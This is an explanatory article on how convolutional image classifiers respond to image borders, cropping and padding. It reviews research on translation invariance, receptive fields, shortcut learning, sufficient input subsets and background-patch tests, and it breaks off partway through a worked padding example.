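# Image borders, framing and shortcuts in convolutional image classifiers

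## How a convolutional classifier receives a framed image

A convolutional image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and scores each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. During training, an algorithm goes through many labelled photographs and adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, so that the right class scores higher. Researchers measure accuracy on a test set, a separate batch of photographs that usually comes from the same source. The best-known source is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including tench, goldfish and great white shark.

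This procedure does not require the score to depend on the object. A photograph's framing is the position and size of the object in the picture and the amount of surroundings shown. Its context is everything in the image outside the labelled object, and its border is the strip within some stated distance of the edge. Where any of these tends to accompany the label, a network can use it to gain accuracy. An ordinary test set will not expose this, because its photographs come from people with the same habits as those who took the training photographs.

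Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, describe convolutional networks as still important in research and industrial deployment, partly because they need fewer training images than their main rival, the newer vision transformers. They give no figures for any industry. The only use they discuss in detail is measuring image quality. LPIPS, a standard metric for judging the output of image generators, compares pictures using a convolutional classifier's internal features.

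### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In an operation called convolution, the first layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across them. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one entry in a new grid, the feature map. The weights are the same at every position, so a kernel that responds strongly to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge is. A layer has many kernels and produces one feature map from each, and the next layer takes all these maps as input. Between layers the network applies a nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative values with zero.

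The distance between stops is the stride. With a stride of 2 the kernel skips every other position, and the feature map comes out half as wide and half as high. Pooling shrinks the map in a similar way: a window slides across it and keeps only the largest value, or the average, at each stop. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the bookkeeping. For an input of width i, a kernel of width k, a stride of s, and p zeros added at each end, the output has width

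o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 3 × 3 kernel with p = 1 turns a 224-pixel input into a 224-wide map at stride 1 and a 112-wide map at stride 2.

ResNet-50 repeats such reductions until a 224 × 224 input becomes a 7 × 7 map with 2,048 channels (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*). The map's 49 positions still follow the rough layout of the image, with the top-left entry centred on the top-left of the input.

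How the network turns its last feature maps into class scores matters a good deal for framing. Early designs flattened these maps into a list and passed it to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position and can therefore treat the same feature differently in different places. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean over all positions. They mainly wanted to reduce overfitting, and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel images, the change lowered the test error from 10.88% to 10.41%. They also pointed out that averaging "sums out the spatial information", which should make the network less sensitive to where things are. ResNet-50 uses the same method to average each of its 2,048 final channels, and its last layer turns the averages into 1,000 class scores.

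### Equivariance and invariance

The expectation that such a network ignores position rests on two properties, equivariance and invariance. Both describe how a function f, which is the network or some part of it, responds to a shift T of the image x. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines f as equivariant if f(Tx) = Tf(x), so that shifting the input shifts the output by a matching amount, and as invariant if f(Tx) = f(x), so that shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. Convolution at stride 1 is equivariant. A classifier should be invariant, since moving a goldfish to the left of the image doesn't change its class.

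Global average pooling should make an equivariant stack of convolutions invariant to translation, because moving a pattern within a feature map does not change the map's mean. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) set out this argument in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* before challenging it. The argument holds exactly under some conditions. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) reports that moving the object within the canvas changed none of the top predictions of a CIFAR-10 network with no downsampling and a global average at the end.

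Most networks in use downsample, however, which breaks the equivariance. For example, keeping the larger value of each successive pair in the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 gives 0 1 0, with a mean of 1/3. After the row shifts one step to the right, the result is 0 1 1, with a mean of 2/3. After one more step, the mean is 1/3 again. (A single 1 moving from the third place to the fourth would leave the result unchanged, which is what textbooks mean when they say pooling tolerates small shifts.) *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) attributes modern convolutional networks' lack of shift equivariance to strides above 1. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found the same rise and fall in accuracy on handwritten digits, with peaks when the shift was a multiple of the pooling window and dips in between. On a 160-class subset of ImageNet, with shifts of up to 50 pixels, VGG-16 (an older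 network with fully connected layers) lost an average of 9 percentage points compared with its accuracy on unshifted images. A variant with global average pooling at several depths lost 5.

Training can give a network some of the translation invariance that its architecture lacks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) attribute the common belief in built-in invariance partly to confusion between the two properties. They trained seven networks to recognise small items, 50 pixels wide, at the left edge of a black 224-pixel canvas, then showed them the same items elsewhere on the canvas. Most networks that started from random weights did well only at or near the trained location. Networks first trained on ImageNet did better at new locations in every case, though not perfectly. Biscione and Bowers suspect that this is because the random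 crops used in ImageNet training put each object in many places. One result is hard to explain simply. Adding global average pooling to an untrained VGG-16 brought it to 98%, yet an untrained ResNet-50, which already has that layer, failed. They do not know why, though the checkerboard pattern in its errors suggests that the strides may be involved.

### Zero padding and the receptive field

The equivariance argument also depends on the image having no edges. A 3 × 3 kernel centred on a corner pixel extends past the image, so the network needs a rule for the missing values. If it skips these positions, the feature map shrinks at every layer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, gives an example in which ten layers of 5 × 5 kernels reduce a 240 × 240 pixel image to 200 × 200 pixels, removing about 30% of its area, all from the outside. The usual remedy is zero padding, which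 adds a frame of zeros around the feature map before each convolution. For a kernel of odd width k at stride 1, a frame (k − 1)/2 pixels wide keeps the map at its original size.

With zero padding, a kernel at the border also covers zeros that are not part of the scene. The same pattern can therefore produce a different response there than in the middle of the image, and later layers can carry the difference inward.

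How far inward depends on the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one unit of a layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r for a plain chain of L layers with kernel widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, …:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

with one term for each layer. Every layer adds its kernel width less one, multiplied by all the strides before it. Three 3 × 3 layers at stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first of them has stride 2, the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. Early strides therefore do much of the work. Araujo and colleagues list 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for the deeper ResNet-152.

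With a 224-pixel input, the receptive field of each of the 49 final positions in ResNet-50 contains the entire picture, border included. Nearly four fifths of the field's area falls outside the picture, where there is only padding. The geometry therefore doesn't guarantee that a unit in the middle of the last map responds mainly to the middle of the photograph, but there is some evidence for that intuition. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within the field follows a bell curve around its centre and that the region with real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. The formula therefore gives only an upper bound on the region a unit uses.

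### How a photograph becomes an input

Before any of this, software cuts the photograph to a fixed size, and it does so differently in training and in testing.

Training typically uses a random resized crop. By default, *RandomResizedCrop* in the deep-learning library PyTorch picks a rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the image's area, with a width-to-height ratio between 3/4 and 4/3, and stretches or shrinks it to the required square. The classifier might receive a whole dog in one pass over the data and only its ear and some carpet in the next.

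In testing the usual procedure resizes the image so that its shorter side has a set length and then cuts a square from the centre. Touvron and colleagues link the choice of the centre to photographers' habit of putting the important thing there. (They also show that the two procedures present the same object at different sizes.)

The central crop removes more than one might guess. With the original ResNet-50 weights, according to PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation, the shorter side becomes 256 pixels and the crop is 224 pixels square. For a square photograph:

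- area before the crop: 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels
- area after it: 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels
- share discarded: 1 − 50,176/65,536 = 23.4%

The crop removes a strip only 16 pixels wide from each side of a square picture. A photograph with the common 3:2 ratio is resized to 384 × 256, and the same crop removes 49% of it. The preprocessing for the library's current default weights resizes to 232 pixels instead, which reduces the loss for a square picture to 6.8%.

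The border of a convolutional network's input is seldom the border of the photograph. In testing, it lies somewhat inside the photographer's frame. In training, it can fall almost anywhere, including through the object. An experiment on "the edge of the image" therefore has to specify whether it means the edge of the input or the edge of the photograph.

### Shortcuts and spatial shifts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the field its working definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The rule relies on a cue that happens to accompany the label. Their best-known example in 2020 was texture bias, in which standard networks labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

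Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a small fully connected network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer predicted the class, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. They add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut "by design". That was a reasonable reading of the equivariance argument, though much of the later dispute concerns how wrong it is. They also concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. People disagree, for example, about whether a classifier should use the grass under a cow to identify it, although the intended rule for stars and moons is uncontroversial.

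To expose a shortcut one has to change the conditions. Where the change concerns framing, and the classes stay as they were, it is a spatial shift, and there are several kinds:

- Cropping cuts away part of the surroundings, and sometimes part of the object.
- Translation moves the object within the frame and keeps its size.
- A change of object size makes the object larger or smaller in the frame.
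- Reframing is what happens when someone takes the picture again from another spot or at another angle: position, size and surroundings all change together.
- Added bars are strips of uniform colour along the edges, such as the black ones that fit a wide picture into a square.

Experiments often unintentionally combine translation with added bars. Shifting a finished photograph to the right leaves a gap on the left, and if the gap is filled with black, the experiment tests the effect of the added bar as well as the shift. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues avoided this by tiling copies of the image around the original before moving it. Kayhan and van Gemert deliberately added bars up to 512 pixels wide to test how far from the edge a network could still distinguish positions.

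There are three competing views on why convolutional classifiers respond to image borders and framing. The first is that classifiers learn this from photographs, because people compose pictures in regular ways. The second is that padding and downsampling cause it, regardless of what the photographs look like. The third is that much of this behaviour is not a fault, because surroundings are often good evidence about the object. Proponents of these views disagree about whether classifiers use the border more or less in deeper layers, how much accuracy classifiers lose when images are cropped, shifted or reframed, and whether measurements inside the network can predict that loss.

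## The view that photographs teach the shortcut

An airliner in a photograph usually has sky around it and a container ship has water, and the photographer chose how much of either to include. The strip along the edge of a picture therefore often carries information about the class, in test photographs as well as in training ones. On this view, a network that uses the strip has learned something true about its data, and any sufficiently capable learner would learn the same thing from the same photographs, whatever its architecture.

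It isn't obvious, though, that training should lead a network to use the surroundings when the object is fully visible. A network that can recognise a ship doesn't need the water around it. The argument that photographs teach the shortcut therefore has to start by explaining why a network uses one cue when another would work at least as well.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this in terms of a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Only predictivity would matter for an ideal statistical learner.

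Their main experiment uses artificial data, which lets them set both quantities by hand. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core cue c and a shortcut cue s. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The core cue has a predictivity of 0.9, which requires a μ of about 1.28. The shortcut's predictivity is the same or lower. The network receives neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

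x = a·s·u + b·c·v,

where u and v are fixed random directions of length one. The ratio a/b sets the shortcut's relative availability. The larger it is, the more of the variation in the input comes from the shortcut.

After training a network on 3,200 such examples, Hermann and colleagues test it on a 30 × 30 grid of combinations of s and c and measure whether its decisions follow the sign of s or the sign of c. They then subtract the same score for the optimal classifier, which also uses the shortcut somewhat because the two cues are correlated. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, for example, the optimal classifier gives s about two fifths of the weight it gives c. The difference between the two scores is the shortcut bias, which is zero for a network that uses the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

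When the two cues were equally predictive, networks relied on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53 out of a maximum of 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Linear models had very little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.

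Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. The network's output is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification (a or b) and μ. By that rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 overtakes a core cue with 0.9 once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because it assumes very little noise, uses a quadratic approximation for part of the network's mathematics, and shows a difference between the cues only in a ninth derivative.

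The effect also appears in images. Hermann and colleagues drew 224-pixel images containing a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core cue, and they made a cue more available by enlarging its shape. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, was biased towards the circle when the circle was larger and the two colours were equally predictive. At an availability ratio of 4, the bias persisted even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

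In a square image, a border one tenth of the image's width on each side covers 36% of the picture (1 − 0.8²). If that border is all sky, so much of the input is blue that the network may come to use it even if the aeroplane is better evidence. This extrapolates from the results of Hermann and colleagues, who placed their shapes at random and so tested area, not closeness to the edge.

The same pattern did appear in more natural images. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, ResNet-18 used the background much more than the optimal classifier would have. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds shown outside their usual habitat.

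These results support the view but weaken its claim about "any capable learner", because linear and nonlinear networks trained on identical data ended up with different biases. The photographs determine which cues predict the class, but the architecture also affects which of those cues the network uses. If something in a convolutional network made the border easier to extract, the border's availability would rise without any change in the photographs.

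### Cues that researchers have found in photographs

The clearest example of a cue that comes entirely from the data is a text tag in Pascal VOC, an older collection of labelled photographs. One fifth of the horse pictures contained a tag giving their source, and classifiers used it to recognise horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered this in 2019, as Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) recount in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a cue in artificial padding, according to Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. This padding is filler in the picture itself, not the zeros that a network adds around its feature maps.

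The photographs are enough to explain the horse tag shortcut, without a theory of convolution. The tag accompanied the horse label, was easy to detect, and is visible to anyone who looks through them.

Other traces are much harder to see. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, looked for evidence of where in the original photograph a crop came from. A lens focuses different colours in slightly different places, which leaves coloured fringes along sharp edges, an effect called chromatic aberration. The direction and width of the fringes depend on their position relative to the centre of the lens. Lenses also darken pictures slightly towards the edges, which is called vignetting.

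Van Hoorick and Vondrick cut 96-pixel-wide squares from a collection of about 700,000 high-resolution Flickr photographs and trained a ResNet-18 to tell which cell of a 4 × 4 grid each square came from. The network was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. It did best on squares with a lot of texture, often with visible colour fringes, and poorly on smooth or blurry ones. When they shrank the green channel of the test photographs slightly, which exaggerates the fringes, accuracy rose considerably.

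They then built a larger model to detect whether someone had cropped a photograph. It combined 16 of these squares with a 224 × 149 pixel thumbnail of the whole picture. Half the photographs were crops that kept between 50% and 90% of the original width and height. The model was right 86% of the time, while 16 people who judged 100 of the photographs were right 67% of the time. A version that received only the thumbnail reached 79%. It relied mostly on composition, such as a face cut in half. When Van Hoorick and Vondrick tested it on pictures they had deliberately taken with a tilted phone, its accuracy fell to 58%, while a version that received only the squares reached 70%.

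The thumbnail result is the relevant one for ordinary classifiers because their input is about the same size. Shrinking a photograph to 224 pixels mostly removes fine colour fringes but preserves composition, and exaggerating the fringes made no difference to the thumbnail model.

Van Hoorick and Vondrick trained their networks to find crops, so their results don't show that classifiers use traces of position as a shortcut to class. A lens adds the same fringes to a picture of a goldfish as to a picture of a shark. The fringes would help a classifier only if they were correlated with the label, for example because most pictures of one class came from one kind of camera. A link between composition and class is easier to believe, since people do frame a portrait of a dog and a picture of a container ship differently.

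Shortcuts can also lie in an image's spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from low-frequency ones that change slowly across the picture to high-frequency ones that make up fine texture. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, trained ResNet-18 on four synthetic datasets with four classes each. In each dataset, one class contained waves from only one frequency band, and this band was different in each dataset. The network learned that class first every time, even when the band was the highest. Earlier work on regression had found that networks learn low frequencies first, but in classification the order depended on which frequencies distinguished a class from the others.

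Wang and colleagues used photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time, ranked the frequencies by how much removing each one hurt classification of a given class, and kept only the top 5%. Networks could still recognise container ships and Siamese cats from what was left. When they applied the filters for these two classes to photographs of other things, the predictions shifted towards container ships and Siamese cats.

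Testing frequencies one at a time for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have taken an estimated 8,500 hours, so Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a search that tests random groups of frequencies and narrows them down over six stages. The search took 198 hours and found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. In the most extreme case, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens and 94% of the same photographs after the filter had removed all but about 5% of their frequencies.

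Classes with a frequency shortcut did better than other classes on blurred or noisy photographs, which keep most of their texture, and worse on paintings, cartoons and toys. The network with the strongest tendency towards these shortcuts, a compact transformer, scored 57.7% on corrupted images, compared with 48.9% for ResNet-50, although the two had nearly equal accuracy on clean images.

Frequencies belong to the image as a whole, so these results don't point to the border in particular. They do help with the question of cause. The standard vision transformer in the 2025 study has no stack of zero-padded convolutions, yet it learned the same kind of shortcut, as one would expect if the photographs are responsible. The number of shortcuts a network seems to have also depends partly on the search method. On the same ten classes, the new search found six strong shortcuts and the old one found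 two.

### Sufficient input subsets

The most direct evidence about borders comes from Carter and colleagues, who asked how little of a picture a trained network needs. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, f is the network's confidence in the answer it gave for the whole image, and τ is a threshold such as 0.9. Masking a pixel means replacing it with the average value over all images, which is zero after the usual normalisation.

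The original procedure finds such a set by working backwards:

1. Take an image that the network classifies with confidence of at least τ.
2. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, on its own, and record the network's confidence each time.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence lowers the confidence least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the whole image is masked.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence is back above τ.

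The restored pixels are the subset. This procedure is practical for CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels. But an input to Inception v3, the convolutional network that Carter and colleagues mainly used for ImageNet, has 89,401 pixels, and the procedure would need about 4 billion runs of the network for one image. They therefore wrote a faster version that masks 100 pixels per round and uses the gradient, which estimates in a single calculation how masking each pixel would change the confidence. The subsets it finds are always sufficient, but may be larger than necessary.

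Carter and colleagues ran the faster version on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with a threshold of 0.9, and mapped the retained pixels, which were concentrated along the image borders. On average, 9.14% of an image was enough for 90% confidence, but this varied by class from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of the retained pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

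Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. They insist that this is not an ordinary error, because the patterns are real and also occur in the test set.

To support that claim, they trained new networks on the remnants. They ranked the pixels of every ImageNet image with the backward procedure, kept the top 10% and set the rest to zero. An Inception v3 trained and tested on these images reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the standard network on whole images. On CIFAR-10, where they kept 5% of the pixels (about 51 per image), ResNet-18 scored 95.0% on the remnants and 95.2% on whole images. Four people who tried to classify a sample of the 5% remnants averaged 19.2% accuracy.

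Carter and colleagues also compared subset sizes for correctly and incorrectly classified CIFAR-10 images. At every threshold, the correctly classified images had larger subsets. One would expect the opposite, since the networks were less confident about the images they got wrong, and when confidence starts lower, fewer pixels can be removed before it falls below the threshold. Carter and colleagues suggest that reliance on small, meaningless patterns may be causing some of the errors. That's possible, though images that are hard to classify may differ from easy ones in other ways that affect subset size.

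When Carter and colleagues randomly dropped a fifth of the pixels in training and testing, the subsets grew. ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 75.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and fell by 1.5 points on clean ones. This fits the idea that networks learn fragile patterns because nothing in ordinary training discourages them from doing so.

### How much the border map proves

The border concentration is the part of this work that matters most here, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

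In the main CIFAR-10 results, the retained pixels for ResNet-20 formed a dense band along the bottom edge. The algorithm produced this band because masking any of several pixels often leaves the confidence unchanged, and the program broke these ties in a fixed way. Carter and colleagues report that when they added a tiny amount of random noise to break the ties, the concentration moved to the middle of the image.

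The ImageNet map comes from the faster, gradient-based search, and the choice of search affects where the remaining pixels fall. When Carter and colleagues ran the faster search on CIFAR-10, removing one pixel at a time, most of the remaining pixels were near the edges, unlike in the maps from the original procedure. They answer that every subset is sufficient whichever algorithm finds it. That is true, and it supports their claim that networks can be confident about nonsense, but it doesn't show that an ImageNet network finds most of its evidence at the border. The border pattern could come from the search, and the original procedure is too slow to run on ImageNet as a check.

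The faster search may leave the border until last because it often starts by removing pixels on the object. Carter and colleagues were somewhat surprised that it often removed the most salient pixels first. Gradients tend to be large on the object, both positive and negative, so the pixels whose removal seems most likely to raise the confidence are often there too.

Carter and colleagues also trained Inception v3 on a random 10% of each image's pixels, and it reached 64.5%, about 7 points below the 71.4% for the chosen pixels. A random tenth of a 299-pixel image has about as many pixels as a thumbnail 95 pixels wide, so it isn't surprising that a network can learn from it. The gap is much wider on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 reached 95.0% on the chosen pixels and 51.3% on random ones.

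Even that gap may not come from evidence in the photographs. The search chooses pixels that keep the first network confident in its answer, so the positions of those pixels can themselves reveal the answer. Carter and colleagues guarded against one form of this by selecting pixels for the class the network predicted instead of the true class, but on CIFAR-10 the two match about 95% of the time. They report no test in which a new network received only the positions of the retained pixels, without their colours.

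One of Carter and colleagues' own results suggests that the leak is real. A ResNet-20 trained on the 5% subsets that a ResNet-18 had selected scored 94.9%, compared with 92.5% for the same architecture trained on whole images. VGG-16 improved as well, from 93.7% to 94.9%. Deleting 95% of a picture cannot add information about what is in it, and both scores are almost identical to ResNet-18's 94.8% accuracy on its own subsets. The simplest explanation is that the two networks learned to infer ResNet-18's answer from the subsets. This would also explain why a second ResNet-18, trained only on whole images, got just 25.8% of the first one's subsets right. Carter and colleagues interpret that low score as a sign that each network relies on its own set of patterns, which is compatible with this explanation.

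Masking also creates a spatial pattern that no photograph contains. Saachi Jain and colleagues (2022) called this problem missingness bias, because there is no neutral way to delete a pixel and blacking it out can itself push a network towards certain answers. In Carter and colleagues' tests, the standard Inception v3 classified only 0.75% of images correctly when given a random tenth of their pixels, but a network trained on such images reached 64.5%. The masked images therefore contained useful information that the standard network could not use. Even if that network is 90% confident when given scattered border pixels on a blank field, it may behave quite differently on the intact photograph.

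Finally, a subset of pixels can be sufficient for a confident answer even if the network doesn't rely on it. Carter and colleagues' full procedure can return several sufficient subsets of the same image that share no pixels. If one lies on the border and another on the object, neither is necessary. In the terms used for position information, the border map shows that class information is encoded at the edge, at least for masked images. To show that the network uses this information, one would have to change the border of an otherwise intact picture and see whether the prediction changes.

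The border in the map is also that of Inception v3's cropped input, not that of the photograph.

The pizza and panda examples are still good evidence that a network can base a confident answer on the surroundings alone. Carter and colleagues also show a vision transformer example with the same kind of scattered subset, which is further evidence against convolution being the cause. There is only weak evidence that networks depend on the border more than on other parts of the picture.

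### Patch tests

A research group around Lior Shamir uses a simpler method that needs neither the search nor the masking. They cut a small piece out of the background and test whether a network can name the class from that piece alone. Shamir first did this in 2008 with face datasets. The pieces excluded the face, hair and clothing, but accuracy on several of the datasets was still well above chance. The group has since reported similar results for object recognition, astronomy and cancer pathology.

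The latest and broadest of these tests used farm and plant photographs. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues, 2026) tested four convolutional architectures (ResNet50V2, DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG16) on eight datasets. Each network started with ImageNet weights and was then trained on whole images from one dataset. Dalal and colleagues cut five 20 × 20 pixel patches from every test image, one from each corner and one from the centre, and enlarged them to the network's input size. A patch that size covers 0.8% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The networks were not trained on patches.

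Accuracy on the patches, averaged over the networks and patch positions, was above chance (one divided by the number of classes) for six of the eight datasets. Dalal and colleagues count Oxford-102 and PlantDoc as at chance. They then repeated the test on the four datasets with the largest margins over chance, using the same number of images from every class.

| Dataset | Classes | Chance | Whole images | Patches | Patches with classes balanced |
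|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Above chance for two of four networks |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | Close to chance |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | Above chance for all four networks |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | Clearly above chance for one network, marginally for another |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 9.1% | 77.5% | 16.9% | No test |
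| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% | No test |
| Oxford-102 | 102 | 0.98% | 86.2% | 1.7% | No test |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% | No test |

The last column changes how these results should be read. Patch accuracy on DeepWeeds, a set of Australian weed photographs, is more than 40 points above chance, which makes it one of the strongest cases by that measure. But that measure takes chance to be one divided by the number of classes, which is the wrong baseline when some classes are much more common than others. A network that gives every patch the same answer will be right as often as that class occurs. If one class supplied about half the test images, always choosing it would give an accuracy of about 50%.

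The DeepWeeds figures fit this explanation closely. All 20 combinations of network and patch position scored between 51.3% and 55.0%, a narrow range for such different architectures. Average recall, the share of each class's images that the network identifies correctly, was close to 11%. A network that gave every image the same label would also average about 11% with nine classes, because it would identify all the images of one class and none of the other eight. When the classes were balanced, accuracy fell to about chance.

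The same is true of InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 on WeedCrop. On balanced classes, their accuracy was 50%, their average precision 25% and their average F1 score 33%. (Precision is the share of a network's answers for a class that are correct, and F1 combines precision and recall.) A network that always names the same one of two classes would get these scores. Its precision would be 50% for that class and 0% for the other, and its F1 scores would be 67% and 0%. So although their patch accuracy was around 90% before balancing, these two networks learned nothing from the WeedCrop patches that helps to tell a crop from a weed.

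DenseNet121 and VGG16 did retain some ability to classify WeedCrop images, with precision of 77–78% and F1 of about 45–54%. Precision alone makes their performance look better than it is. A network would get high precision and a low F1 if it rarely predicted one of the classes but was usually right when it did.

On OpenSprayer, a set of field images from an aerial or spraying platform, by contrast, all four networks stayed above chance after balancing, and the drop was modest. Its patches do contain information about the class, and networks trained only on whole images can use it.

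What that information is remains unclear. Dalal and colleagues call the patches "background-dominated" because some of them may include part of the plant. In a picture of a field taken from above, a weed could easily extend into a corner, and then the network would be recognising the weed. If the patches do show only background, the cue could be soil colour, the density of the surrounding vegetation, or the light on the day someone took the pictures. Dalal and colleagues say that their test cannot separate these possibilities. (The same patches have also been the subject of work on hidden neurons, which belongs with the question of internal measures.)

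The balanced test is limited because it used only one random selection of images per dataset, and that selection is small where the rarest class is small. Sugarcane and PlantVillage, with margins of 7.8 and 6.2 points, had no balanced test, so class frequencies may explain part of their results too. Of the six datasets above chance, only OpenSprayer gives clear evidence for every network. That is much less evidence than one would expect if contextual bias were a recurring characteristic of convolutional classifiers, as Dalal and colleagues describe it.

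A low score on the patches doesn't show that a network ignores the background, either. Enlarging a 20-pixel square to 224 pixels produces a blur unlike anything in the training set. A network could therefore fail on patches from Oxford-102, a set of flower photographs, and still use the leaves around a flower in the original picture.

Unlike the border map, the patch test can separate colour and texture from position. Cutting out a corner and enlarging it to fill the input removes any sign that it came from a corner. Whatever the networks use in the OpenSprayer patches must therefore be colour and texture, which they could learn from the photographs without any information about where the edge is.

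## The view that padding and downsampling build the border in

Kayhan and van Gemert placed the same small picture in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of an image and trained a network to identify the corner. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5 × 5 kernel, followed by a maximum over all positions. It was right every time, although by the equivariance argument it should have done no better than guessing. Photographers' habits can't explain this, because both classes contained the same picture.

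The architectural view rests on two mechanisms. Padding makes the network respond differently near the edge than elsewhere, and downsampling makes its response to a pattern depend on how the pattern lines up with the grid of positions the network keeps.

### How far padded zeros spread

A unit in a feature map depends on padding if at least one padded zero enters its calculation, either directly or through an earlier layer. Take a 7 × 7 map, the size of ResNet-50's last one, and apply 3 × 3 kernels at stride 1 with one pixel of padding. In the first layer, only kernels centred on the outermost ring overlap the zeros. In the second layer, kernels centred one ring further in take values from that outer ring, and so on. After L layers on an n × n map, the number of affected units is n² − (n − 2L)², until none are left:

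| Layers | Unaffected units | Affected units | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 24 | 49% |
| 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 40 | 82% |
| 3 | 1 | 48 | 98% |
| 4 | 0 | 49 | 100% |

On a 224 × 224 map, zero padding in the first layer affects 224² − 222² = 892 of 50,176 units, or 1.8%. Without downsampling, its influence would take 112 layers to reach the centre. Downsampling makes it spread much faster. One padded layer affects 7% of a 56 × 56 map, 14% of a 28 × 28 map and 27% of a 14 × 14 map, in addition to any effects carried over from earlier layers.

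These counts don't measure how strongly the zeros affect a unit. A few zeros among thousands of inputs may barely matter, and Luo and colleagues' bell curve suggests that distant ones usually don't. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) showed the effect by running a traffic-light detector on an all-zero input and averaging the feature maps in each layer. The first layer's average map was uniform, and the second's was uniform except for a one-pixel rim. In later layers the rim thickened into lines parallel to the edges, and from about the eighth layer these lines spread inwards. The same lines appeared in maps averaged over real road scenes.

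Zero padding shows up even around an image of zeros because each layer also adds a learned constant, called a bias. After the first layer, the blank image is no longer zero, but the padding added before the next layer is.

The effect is also visible in image enlargement, where software often processes a large picture in tiles. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) shows a cross-shaped seam where four enlarged tiles meet, and a much weaker seam when the software discards more of each tile's edge.

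### Telling identical patches apart

Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network had no earlier layers to carry a border effect inward, and it didn't need any. A one-row example shows how it could work. Take a kernel of width 3 that copies every value one place to the left:

| Input row | Output with ordinary padding | Output with full convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
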